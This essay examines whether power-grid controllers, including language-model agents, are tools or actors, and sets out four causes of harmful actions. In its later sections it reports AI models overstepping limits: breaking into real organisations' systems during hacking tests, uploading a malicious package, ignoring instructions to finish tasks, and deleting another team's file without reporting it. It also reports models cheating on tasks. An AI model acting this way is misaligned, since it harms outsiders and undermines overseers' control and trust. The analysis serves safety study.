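The behavioural test assumes that the system adapts almost perfectly. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 came close enough, because it adjusted to many kinds of task, but they admit that it is unclear how far language models meet this assumption. When a system doesn't meet it, the test can err in both directions. A controller that is too limited to exploit a guaranteed outcome will look as though it never intended that outcome. A language-model agent that gives different answers to the same question will appear to change its policy for no reason, so testers need to repeat each condition many times before comparing results.

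The other main assumption is that the investigators and the system share a causal model. Ward and colleagues use an old example from philosophy in which a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but in his model of the world the pedestrian was someone else. A controller might likewise list a circuit only as number 12, while the investigators know that it supplies a hospital. If the controller disconnects circuit 12 to relieve a line, it intends to cut off circuit 12. If the investigators describe the outcome as "the hospital loses power", their test would attribute to the controller an intention about something it does not represent.

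Engineers can check this for an optimiser by reading its equations. For a neural network, they have to infer the model from behaviour or internal activity. Ward and colleagues cite a theoretical result that any system which adapts well enough to changes must contain an approximately correct causal model of its surroundings. This is a reason to expect a capable controller to contain some model, but that model may not divide the world in the same way as the investigators' diagram.

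The number of possible tests is a practical limit, since 20 outcomes already form more than a million sets and a real grid has thousands of outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect the general problem to be very hard to compute, but manageable when only a few outcomes affect the agent's utility. Investigators usually begin with one suspicion, such as that the controller cut off the district to relieve the line, and they can test that directly.

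Testing a controller for intent requires a way to run it again under different conditions, because a single blackout gives only one record of what it did. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents a method for judging intent after such an event. The method measures how much the system's choices could affect the outcome and uses an "intention quotient" to measure how far those choices favoured it. If the record does not contain enough evidence, the method generates similar hypothetical situations and examines what the system would have done in them. A grid company can do this only if it has kept a working simulator and an exact copy of the controller, with the settings it had on the day of the blackout.

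## What separates a tool from an actor

Suppose the grid company in the worked case reruns its optimiser and establishes that the optimiser disconnected the district in order to relieve the line. The company can still call the optimiser a tool with a wrong number in it, while residents who lost power can still say that a computer decided to cut them off. Evidence of intent does not settle whether the optimiser is a tool or an actor, because that question combines several others that can have different answers.

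A tool is something whose effects people explain by the purposes of its makers and users, who answer for those effects. An agent is a system that selects actions by their expected effects on a goal it pursues. A sheepdog is both, because it chooses where to run according to what the sheep will do, but people hold the farmer responsible if it drives the flock onto a road. An actor is an agent to which people attribute an outcome, so that they can ask it for reasons or hold it to account. Whether a controller counts as an actor therefore depends on whether it selects actions by their effects, how much discretion it has, whether it can respond to reasons, and whether anyone can hold it to account.

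### Would it adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water, but the rock would be the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

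The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it reaches the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,$$

against 0.30 if it chooses left. If researchers make the ice so slippery that $p$ falls to 0.25, the two chances swap. A mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice now chooses left, which is evidence that it used to choose right because of where that took it.

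The same method separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered to the mouse only as a means of getting the cheese.

As a borderline case, Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

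An under-frequency relay gives the same result. Suppose the homes behind its breaker install so many solar panels that the district sends power to the grid at midday. Opening the breaker then removes supply and worsens the low frequency, but the relay opens it anyway. Engineers who notice this will adapt the policy themselves, by moving the relay to another district or blocking it whenever power flows outwards.

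The optimiser can adapt within minutes if the change reaches its inputs. If meters show the district supplying 30 megawatts, the optimiser's new calculation will show that disconnecting the district would increase the load on the line. But if engineers have moved the district to a different line and nobody has updated the equations, the optimiser keeps issuing commands suited to the old layout.

A trained switching policy fails this test once its training ends, although the training process passes. Butlin reached a different conclusion about such policies because he asked whether learning from consequences had produced them, whereas Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if the consequences changed now. Even if a grid company retrains its policy every month in an up-to-date simulator, the policy might still disconnect the solar district at midday for weeks between training runs. A language-model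 agent could adapt as soon as it read a note about the solar panels, if it worked out what they implied.

The criterion is most useful to a grid company for identifying who or what adapts each system when the grid changes. Depending on the system, somebody has to tell a relay's engineers, update an optimiser's equations, schedule a retraining run for a learned controller, or write to a language-model agent. A company that thinks of all four as "autonomous" could easily miss one of these jobs.

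The result also depends on which variables investigators include in the model. In a common reinforcement learning design, one network, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and a second network uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed causal model contains two agents with different objectives, since the critic's objective is only to make accurate estimates. A coarser model contains one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. They warn against modelling the critic as an agent while treating the second network as part of its surroundings, because the diagram would then suggest that nothing in the system was trying to influence the world.

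### Agents at a level of description

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) includes this dependence on description in its definition of an agent. It defines an agent as a system that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at a given level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer has chosen to describe the system. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. It is autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus, which differs from acting without a person's approval. It is adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes.

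A switching policy that keeps learning while it runs can be adaptable under one description and not under another. An engineer who records only line loadings and breaker orders may find that it responds to the same loading differently in May than in March, so at that level it has changed its rules and is adaptable. A colleague who reads the program finds one fixed learning procedure that has processed more data by May, so at that level the policy is not adaptable. Both descriptions are correct and consistent with each other. The relay is not adaptable under either description, since its threshold stays where the engineers set it.

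Floridi and Sanders also offer a "mind-less morality", in which observers set a threshold on the quantities they measure. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold is that no customer loses supply while a reserve generator is available. If the controller in the worked case counts as an agent at the chosen level, it is evil in this technical sense, because it disconnected the district while the generator was available. That does not necessarily make it responsible, since Floridi and Sanders treat responsibility separately. They accept that animals and organisations can also be moral agents in this sense.

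Investigators might welcome a way to record that a controller did something wrong without settling whether it has a mind. Engineers already do this when they report that a transformer has exceeded its limits, and it is hard to see what calling the transformer evil would add. People also choose the threshold for wrongdoing. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply, raised a harder problem for this approach by asking whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. An observer can establish that a program is adaptable without learning anything about what its designer could have foreseen.

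### Two arguments for keeping machines as tools

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, thinks that Floridi and Sanders allow too many levels of description. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers are "moral entities but not moral agents". She starts from a traditional account on which behaviour counts as action only under five conditions:

1. There is an agent with internal mental states, including an intending to act.
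2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause that outward event.
4. The event has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on somebody or something that it can help or harm.

She finds it plausible that computers meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states. For example, the optimiser's calculation causes a command that opens the breaker, and people lose power. But in her view computers have no mental states, and even if we credited them with some, they would have no intendings to act, because those arise from an agent's freedom.

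Computers are still subject to moral evaluation in a way that rocks are not, because people create and deploy them on purpose. When someone acts with a computer, the designer, the machine and the user all contribute to the action, and Johnson says moral evaluation should cover all three.

The premise about freedom is the most contestable. Johnson contrasts people, who can reason about what to do and choose, with machines, which behave from necessity once people have deployed them. Anyone who thinks human choices also have causes will want to know what this freedom is. If it is acting on one's own reasons without compulsion, as many philosophers believe, machines might have it to varying degrees. Johnson uses the traditional account as a standard without defending it, and she recognises that opponents could attack it.

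Johnson also argues that future computers will be products of human decisions, however independently they behave. This is true, but people are also products of their parents' decisions, and they still act for themselves. A defender of Johnson could reply that engineers design a grid controller to minimise a cost function and then connect it to a breaker, and that parents do not create children in this way.

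Her point about description doesn't depend on freedom, and the worked case supports it. She holds that a computer considered apart from the people who design and use it is an abstraction, and that this is the wrong level for discussing moral agency. The optimiser's setting of 150 is an error only because the engineers had planned 15,000, so an investigator who studied only the program would find no fault.

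The philosopher Philip Brey (2014) proposed a similar compromise. He uses the term "moral factor" for anything that has moral implications within a network of people and things, which lets him assess artefacts morally without calling them moral agents. He leaves open that some future robots might be capable of moral deliberation in ways that make them resemble human agents.

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that we should not describe robots as persons or give them legal or moral responsibility. She writes that people own robots completely and determine the robots' goals, either directly or by specifying how the robots acquire their intelligence. She also holds that humanising robots dehumanises real people and leads to poor decisions about how to allocate resources and responsibility.

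Ownership alone does little to show that something is a tool, since farmers own sheepdogs, and a sheepdog is an actor. Her claim that people determine a robot's goals is accurate for the optimiser but needs qualifying for a trained policy, because its designers choose how it learns but don't know everything it will learn. Choosing the training process may be enough to make them answerable for what the policy does, but it doesn't mean they could have predicted a particular command to a particular breaker.

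The argument about responsibility is stronger. If a grid company could close an investigation by saying that the optimiser had decided to disconnect the district, it would have less reason to check its other penalties. This is a prediction about how institutions behave, and Bryson's opponents can share the worry but propose other remedies.

In a later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson argues that research could not discover whether AI systems ought to have moral agency. Societies construct both their machines and their ethics, she argues, so they have to decide what place machines should have. She assumes that ethics is the set of behaviours that maintains a society, and she would hold a machine's owner or operator responsible for what it does, or its manufacturer if it malfunctions. The conference version of the paper concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged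 to".

She is recommending a policy, so evidence that a controller has goals, or even intent, does not refute her position. For the same reason, her position is open to revision. If a society found that it ran better by treating some machines as answerable, as many societies have done with companies, her assumption about ethics would support doing so.

### Organisations as agents

People already speak of companies as doing things and blame them for what they do. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defended this way of speaking in their book *Group Agency* (2011), and *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that social scientists cannot make sense of what some organisations do without crediting them with aims, as when economists explain a firm's prices by its pursuit of profit. The second is that if explaining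 a thing's behaviour requires crediting it with some property, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has that property. So we have a provisional reason to believe that some organisations are agents. The argument does not cover pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, or workers who go on strike together, because their individual aims explain everything they do.

A natural objection is that a company's aims are only those of its staff. Suppose a grid company has a three-member panel and a rule to disconnect a district only if a line is about to overload and no reserve is available.

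| | Will the line overload? | Are all reserves unavailable? | Should we disconnect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer B | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the two facts and then applies the rule, the company disconnects the district, although two of the three engineers think it should not. List and Pettit proved more generally that a group cannot always get consistent views by taking a majority vote on each question separately, and it may end up with a view that none of its members holds.

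Not everyone accepts that such a group is an agent in addition to its members. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. A sceptic could say that the panel's three members agreed to follow a procedure and got a result that two of them disliked. That description fits the vote, but it fits less well when the procedure has run for twenty years and its designers have left.

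List extends the argument to AI. He holds that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. Brains, electronics and organisations can all provide these, and he suggests regarding a company as an AI system whose hardware is social. The optimiser plausibly meets all three conditions because it has a model of the grid, costs to minimise and access to breakers. The relay does not meet them, and List is willing to call weaker systems "advanced tools".

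For an agent to be responsible, List also requires that it can judge what is right or permissible and act on that judgement, that it has access to the information the judgement needs, and that it has control over the choice. Animals cannot make such judgements, but well-organised companies can, because they have procedures for considering objections and changing course, and often a department whose job this is. List uses Pettit's word "conversable" for something that people can challenge with reasons in this way. In 2021 he saw no obstacle in principle to a conversable machine, but he did not claim that one existed.

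List discusses a weak point in the comparison between a company and a controller. A company may be able to respond to reasons only because the people in it can, and a controller contains no people. He replies that what matters is whether the whole system responds, however it does so. That is a fair reply about whether a controller could respond to reasons, but it gives an investigator no grounds to think that any particular controller can.

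A tester can check this by giving a controller a reason that its objective leaves out. Suppose the system operator learns that the district contains a dialysis clinic. The optimiser has no input for this, so an engineer would have to turn it into a higher penalty. A language-model agent can read the operator's message and may start the generator instead. But in the October 2026 experiment with inserted sentences, a single sentence could redirect an agent that was not confident of its choice, so a changed decision might show only that the agent is easily swayed. The tester should therefore also send bad reasons, such as that the district's name begins with B, to see whether the agent ignores them. An agent that responds to the clinic but not to the letter has at least the beginnings of what List requires, though it may still be copying the pattern of a good response without judging anything.

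### Who cut off the district?

The actor in the worked case could be the optimiser, the grid company, or the company with the optimiser as one of its parts.

Treating the optimiser as the actor would leave people with nobody to question. Nobody can argue with it about the clinic, and when the engineers discover that the penalty is wrong, they will correct the penalty without asking the optimiser to justify itself. There is still some case for attributing the outage to the optimiser, because it selected the outage as a means.

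Suppose instead that control room staff had worked through the same table of costs by hand and opened the breaker. Everyone would agree that the company had cut off the district. It would be odd if that changed because software did the arithmetic. The company chose the optimiser, gave it this job and connected it to the breaker, so its output is a company decision in much the same way as the panel's vote.

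The company's intention is less clear. Its engineers had settled on a penalty that made cutting off the district the worst option, but the installed settings contained a much smaller one. If the company's intention is the one its engineers adopted, the outage was a slip, like pressing the wrong button. On this reading, the optimiser achieved its aim perfectly while the company failed in its own. If the company's intention is instead whatever guides its operations, it intended the outage and regretted it afterwards. The first reading seems better in the first hour, but it would seem much worse if the company had known about the wrong penalty for a year and left it alone.

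The people involved can still be responsible alongside the company. List holds that a person can bear responsibility for what an AI system does if they had an enacting, authorising or design role. Here, those roles might belong to the operator on shift, the director who approved automatic disconnection and the engineer who entered the penalty.

Treating company and controller as one actor works less well if an outside supplier runs the same controller for ten grid companies and changes it without telling them. A shared objective also doesn't prove that two things are one agent. The method of Kenton and colleagues merges a human and a robot with the same goal into a single agent, which they regard as an error and hope to fix. Philosophers have begun to discuss group agents made up of both humans and AI. A 2025 University of Oxford conference, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*,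 opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such an agent can be blameworthy.

### Sorting the four controllers

The table compares the controllers in their present roles and includes the grid company for contrast. A system has "discretion" if the people in charge have left it something to decide beyond working out what their rules imply.

| | Adapts in operation if its actions have different effects | Changes its own rules | Acts without approval | Has discretion | Responds to reasons outside its objective | People can hold it to account |
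|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relay | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2. Optimiser | Yes, if the change reaches its model | No | Yes | Very little | No | No |
| 3. Trained policy, no longer learning | No | No | Only in simulation | Some, in states its designers did not foresee | No | No |
| 4. Language-model agent | Often, if it learns of the change | Partly, by rewriting its notes | Not on live breakers | Yes, where its instructions are vague | Sometimes | No |
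| Grid company | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Different criteria group the controllers differently. Adaptation groups the optimiser with the language-model agent and the relay with the trained policy, while discretion groups the trained policy with the language-model agent. If acting without approval made something an actor, the relay would be the clearest case and the language-model agent would not qualify. Ranking the controllers by responsiveness to reasons nearly reverses that order. Accountability separates the company from all four controllers, because a regulator can fine a company or restrict its operations, while a controller has no money to lose and, as far as anyone knows, is not harmed by being switched off.

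An engineer who calls a controller "only a tool" and a critic who says it "makes decisions" may both be right. The engineer is usually talking about whether the controller can be held accountable, and the critic about whether it has discretion or chooses actions based on their effects.

### Permissions

Some entries in the table would change if an engineer edited a list of permissions. Suppose a language-model agent can read alarms and draft proposals on Monday. On Tuesday an engineer lets it operate ten breakers, as long as it never disconnects more than 5 megawatts. On Wednesday she removes the limit. The software is identical on all three days, and so is its ability to adapt and respond to reasons. But by Wednesday it acts without approval and can decide on its own whether a district has power.

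The relay is permitted to cut off thousands of people but has no discretion about when to do it. An advisory agent may have wide discretion over what to propose, but it isn't permitted to carry out any of its proposals. Controllers with both permission and discretion deserve the most attention, because only their choices can take effect on the grid without anyone else having made them.

Permissions can also limit the damage from a bad objective. If the company in the worked case had not let its optimiser disconnect districts, the only options would have been the generator at 6,000 and the overload at 20,000. The optimiser would have started the generator even though the penalty in its settings was still wrong.

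Requiring approval is less simple, because a capable controller can take the approval into account. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system whose decisions a human can override, and note that the system will generally do worse if it ignores what it knows about the overrides. Suppose the operator in the worked case approves a fraction $a$ of proposals to disconnect the district, always approves the generator, and has no time for a second proposal if she rejects the first. The expected cost of proposing to disconnect the district is

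$$4{,}500\,a + 20{,}000\,(1-a).$$

At $a = 0.9$ this is 6,050, slightly more than the generator costs. So if the operator rejects one such proposal in ten, the controller will propose the generator instead, even though nobody has corrected the penalty. That adaptation is welcome here, but a controller that learns which proposals get approved might also learn to describe a disconnection in whatever terms the operator rejects least often.

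Even a controller with no permission to act can influence what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which affect what people see by how they order results, and cites the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's term for such technologies, "active mediators". If an agent ranks disconnecting the district first and the operator has thirty seconds to decide, she may approve it with little scrutiny. The company could help by giving her more time or by having the agent show how each option would affect customers.

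### Governing and completing a task

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded to an Axios report that a view common inside his company favoured giving some human decisions to superintelligent AI. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026), he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but said that letting it complete specific tasks was different. His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish.

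Anthropic's CEO had mixed views on such automation. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that he thought more autonomy for AI was clearly desirable in many of these cases because it would save lives. But he accepted that companies might need to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, and to limit how independently AI develops more powerful AI. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, noted that the rivals' stated positions were close to his own. For instance, OpenAI's Sam Altman had also rejected a gradual handover of society's future to AI.

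Amodei's distinction applies to jobs rather than machines, since one model could do either job. Relieving an overloaded line looks like a task. Deciding which neighbourhoods go without power during a week-long shortage looks more like governing, because it means ranking people's claims on something they all need. The two are hard to separate on a grid, where even the correct penalty of 15,000 per megawatt-hour contains a ranking, since it gives a megawatt-hour lost by a clinic the same weight as one lost by a car park.

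A controller that cuts power to districts in an order set by a public authority is completing a task. But if its only instruction is to minimize harm, it has to decide for itself whose harm counts for more. An engineer could turn the first kind of controller into the second by deleting the authority's list from its instructions.

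## When a controller pursues its objective in a way nobody expected

A controller might open a district's breaker while a reserve generator stands ready for several reasons, and the log entry recording the action doesn't show which one applies. Somebody may have entered a wrong number. The number may be right, but the objective may leave out something that matters. The controller may have learned a goal that matched the right one only in training, or it may have registered an explicit limit and exceeded it. Each cause needs a different repair, and a grid company that chooses the wrong repair will probably black out the district again.

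### Four causes of the same command

Misconfiguration is a wrong setting, limit or connection that people make and the controller then follows. The worked case is a pure example. The engineers can find the wrong penalty by comparing the settings with their own plan, without studying the controller. They confirm the cause by rerunning the hour with only the penalty corrected, and the optimiser starts the generator.

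Specification gaming means scoring well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that marks a task complete without solving it. For a grid version, suppose the engineers enter the intended penalty of 15,000 per megawatt-hour, but the objective counts only interruptions longer than five minutes, because the company's reliability statistics leave out shorter ones. A second district of 30 megawatts lies behind the same overloaded line. The controller switches off the two districts in turn, four minutes at a time, for the whole hour. The line stays within its limit and customers lose 30 megawatt-hours, but the recorded loss is zero. The penalty is therefore also zero, and the company saves the 6,000 it would have spent on the generator. A higher penalty wouldn't help, because it would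 still be multiplied by zero.

Engineers who check these settings will find exactly what they meant to enter. They can detect the problem by looking for a gap between the controller's score and an independent measure of what the score was meant to track, such as customers' meter readings. They can then fix it by rewriting the objective to count all lost energy, and should keep checking for further gaps.

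Gaps in a controller's objective are hard to find when nobody knows where to look. Investigators usually have people or language models inspect the record, but Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes whose use a program can detect. A grid company could do the same in its simulator by including a district whose lost supply the objective ignores, then checking whether the controller cuts off that district more than others.

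The optimiser with the wrong penalty also scored well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose, so the two labels overlap. "Misconfiguration" describes what people did, and "specification gaming" describes what the controller did with the result. The labels are clearest if "specification gaming" is kept for objectives that engineers wrote as they meant to. Neither label depends on whether the controller meant any harm. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly says that whether a test of an AI model measures what it should depends on whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, not on what the model intended.

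Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the right one only in training. Suppose engineers train a switching policy with the correct penalty, which counts every minute of lost supply. In their simulator, the district has a second supply line, so opening the breaker on the first line moves the demand to the second and nobody loses power. The policy learns to open that breaker whenever the first line is overloaded. Then a repair crew takes the real second line out of service for a week. When the first line next overloads that week, the policy opens the breaker and the district loses power.

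Correcting or raising the penalty achieves nothing here, because the policy never cut anyone off in training and so never incurred it. Engineers who multiply the penalty by a hundred and retrain in the same simulator can expect the same policy. They have to add training scenarios in which the second supply fails, and block the command until the new policy is ready.

To identify this cause, investigators need conditions in which the two goals call for different actions, as when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. They should also check whether the policy is pursuing a goal at all. If the breaker jams and the policy relieves the line in another way that also cuts off the district, it has learned to pursue relieving the line. If it keeps sending the same command, it may have learned only a habit. Investigators also need to know what training rewarded. Syed and colleagues list an agent that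 sends spam to get more "email responses" under goal misgeneralisation, but it would be an equally good example of gaming if its designers had made the number of responses its objective.

The fourth cause is that the controller knowingly disregards a limit. A language-model agent might have a standing instruction never to disconnect a district while a reserve generator is available, receive a reading showing that the generator is available, and disconnect the district anyway because that finishes the job sooner. The optimiser can't do this, because engineers either make a limit impossible for it to cross or let it cross the limit with a set penalty. For the language-model agent, an instruction is only one influence on what it does next, and a habit of finishing tasks, learned in training, may outweigh it.

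The evidence has to show that the agent registered both the limit and the facts. Its written reasoning is a start, but the explanation may be misleading. A better test is to state the facts more clearly. If the agent had overlooked the generator, the clearer message should change what it does. If it acknowledges the generator and disconnects the district anyway, ignorance doesn't explain its conduct.

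Repeating the instruction is a weak fix. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, told 22 models not to cheat on security exercises and found that the strictest wording cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning. A program outside the agent that blocks the command is safer, because it works whether or not the agent follows the instruction.

The table shows whether each controller would still cut off the district after a given change.

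| Change | Misconfiguration | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralisation | Knowing disregard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the penalty to 15,000 | Stops | Continues | Continues | May continue |
| Count every minute of lost supply | Continues | Stops | Continues | May continue |
| Retrain with the second supply sometimes out | Nothing to retrain | Continues | Probably stops | May continue |
| Block the command while a reserve is available | Stops | Stops | Stops at this breaker | Stops at this breaker |

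### Writing rewards for a simulated grid

Learned policies do real-time switching only in simulators, so that is where researchers have seen them behave oddly. In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, RTE supplies a simulator that advances in five-minute steps, and researchers write the reward their controllers learn from.

The simulator puts no price on lost supply. As van der Sar and colleagues explain, the run simply ends if any customer or generator loses its connection to the grid. A blackout therefore costs the controller whatever reward it would have collected afterwards. If it earns 1 at every step and each later reward counts for $\gamma$ times the one before, the most it can lose is

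$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

That is 100 if $\gamma$ is 0.99 but only 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. A designer who lowers $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9, perhaps to make learning easier, makes a blackout count 90% less relative to any immediate penalty, without changing any setting labeled as a penalty. An engineer checking the settings for a misplaced decimal could easily miss this.

The sign of the reward matters even more. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) uses a version of the simulator whose runs last at most 2,016 steps, or one week. Suppose a designer who wants to reduce waste subtracts 1 from the controller's score for every step, with no extra penalty for a blackout. With $\gamma$ equal to one, a controller that keeps the grid running all week scores −2,016,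 while one that blacks out the grid in the first step scores −1, so training would favour the blackout. The designer can prevent this with a large penalty for ending the run early, or a positive reward for each step the grid survives.

Some actions are impossible at a given moment, such as reconnecting a line that is under maintenance. Designers can discourage these through the reward, or they can prevent the policy from choosing them, as Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues did. Their network gives each action $i$ a score $z_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

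$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Setting the score of a forbidden action to minus infinity makes its probability exactly zero, so the controller cannot select it. With a penalty, the controller may still take the action if the reward is large enough. Setting the score this way blocks only the actions that people have listed as forbidden.

Competition organisers have had to prevent shortcuts too. In 2021 they wanted controllers to warn a person before losing control of the grid. A controller that failed gained points if it had raised an alarm in good time, and more if it had named the right part of the grid. It lost points if it had given no timely warning. A controller could have earned these points by raising the alarm constantly, so the organisers limited how often each one could raise it.

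A strange policy is not always a shortcut. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a 2021 policy that completed 96.5% of week-long scenarios on a small test network while switching at only three substations. That may just be an efficient way to run that network, but the policy's score gives little indication of what it would do if a fault disabled one of those substations.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues designed the clearest shortcut themselves. Their 2026 entry kept lines switched off to cancel simulated attacks. That controller used no learned policy, so the shortcut cannot be attributed to a goal it had acquired.

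A simulator can also make a policy prone to goal misgeneralisation by leaving something out. In these competitions, the simulator itself controls voltage and balances supply and demand, so a policy can do well without learning which switching actions raise voltage. In a situation like the one in Spain in April 2025, such a policy might continue to relieve overloaded lines competently while excess voltage caused the grid to collapse.

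### When Anthropic's models entered real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Each model had to find information hidden on a fictional target, in an environment that should have been sealed. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

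The first public account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), judged the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. The models were wrong about where they were, and their instructions had misled them.

In September, Anthropic changed its view in a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident from January. It now judged the models' conduct misaligned, meaning at odds with how their developers want them to behave. It found that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic also conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the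 models said they believed.

Researchers looked beyond the models' own statements by editing what a model had seen just before a harmful step in a recorded run, then rerunning the model many times from that point. This can separate causes that look identical in the original record.

Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real only reduced the share of reruns in which the model acted against it from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read data. A firm prohibition reduced it to zero. The model's conduct depended on a false belief about permission that it had hardly examined.

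Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In reruns from the point where the model committed to this plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share in which it acknowledged that it might be from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time regardless of the evidence. It abandoned that route only when researchers inserted a flat statement that the system was live. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it saw, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

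This comes close to knowing disregard, though the evidence doesn't quite establish it. Researchers showed individual results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled about 1% that way. It could recognise the evidence but rarely did so while pursuing the task. Anthropic found no sign that the model was aware of being dishonest, and the flat statement did deter it. Its behaviour was more like rationalising away an inconvenient fact than accepting the fact and not caring.

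These experiments have limits. The edited records still contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it, and language models did much of the scoring. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, although it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access for a separate inquiry.

The company believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. That makes the configuration error a cause. But in a simulation of such a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. They faced the same error, so the difference came from the models. The harm required both an open connection (the "misconfigured" part) and a model that would misuse it (the "misaligned" part).

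In the fourth incident, which involved a second configuration error, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime attacked outside systems. A grid company should therefore check that its controller has a working way to stop and hand over to the system operator when it cannot complete its task.

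Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes fixes to both the test environments and the models. For the environments, the company now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. This small change would also suit a control room, because "do not disconnect the hospital" still applies after somebody rewires a substation and makes "no command can disconnect the hospital" false.

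### How much conduct varies between models

Other tests also hold the conditions fixed and change the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

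*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario quite close to the worked case. An agent told to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Like the optimiser that relieved the line, the agent completed its task to the detriment of people the task didn't mention. Gray Swan counts this as cheating, along with tampering with a score and crossing a boundary.

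Because every model faced the same scenarios, flaws in the scenarios can't explain why one cheated in fewer than 1% of runs and another in more than 60%. The figures don't show how either would behave in a control room, where the tools and pressures are different. The rates also depend on the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported rates between 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in security exercises by the UK government's AI Security Institute, with two other OpenAI models in between. A grid company choosing between models would learn more by running its own scenarios on each.

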